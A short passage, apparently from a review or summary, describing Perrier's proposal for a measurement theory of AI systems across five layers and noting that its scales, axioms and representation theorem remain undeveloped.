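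The proposal divides AI systems into five layers: physical hardware, systems software, the trained model, its behaviour on tasks, and its wider social setting. Engineers can already measure power consumption in the hardware layer with calibrated instruments. Capability belongs to the behavioural layer, where researchers have to infer it from test results. Perrier suggests additive conjoint measurement for trade-offs between performance and efficiency, but he doesn't specify the experiment.

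He assumes that AI systems have stable hidden attributes, and he would count consistent, coherent and predictive results as evidence for them. The four-benchmark example shows why prediction alone would be weak evidence for any particular attribute.

Most of the theory has yet to be developed. Perrier does not prove a representation theorem for AI systems or test any axiom on data. He calls choosing a suitable scale for each attribute a major theoretical challenge, and he leaves the fuller treatment to later work.
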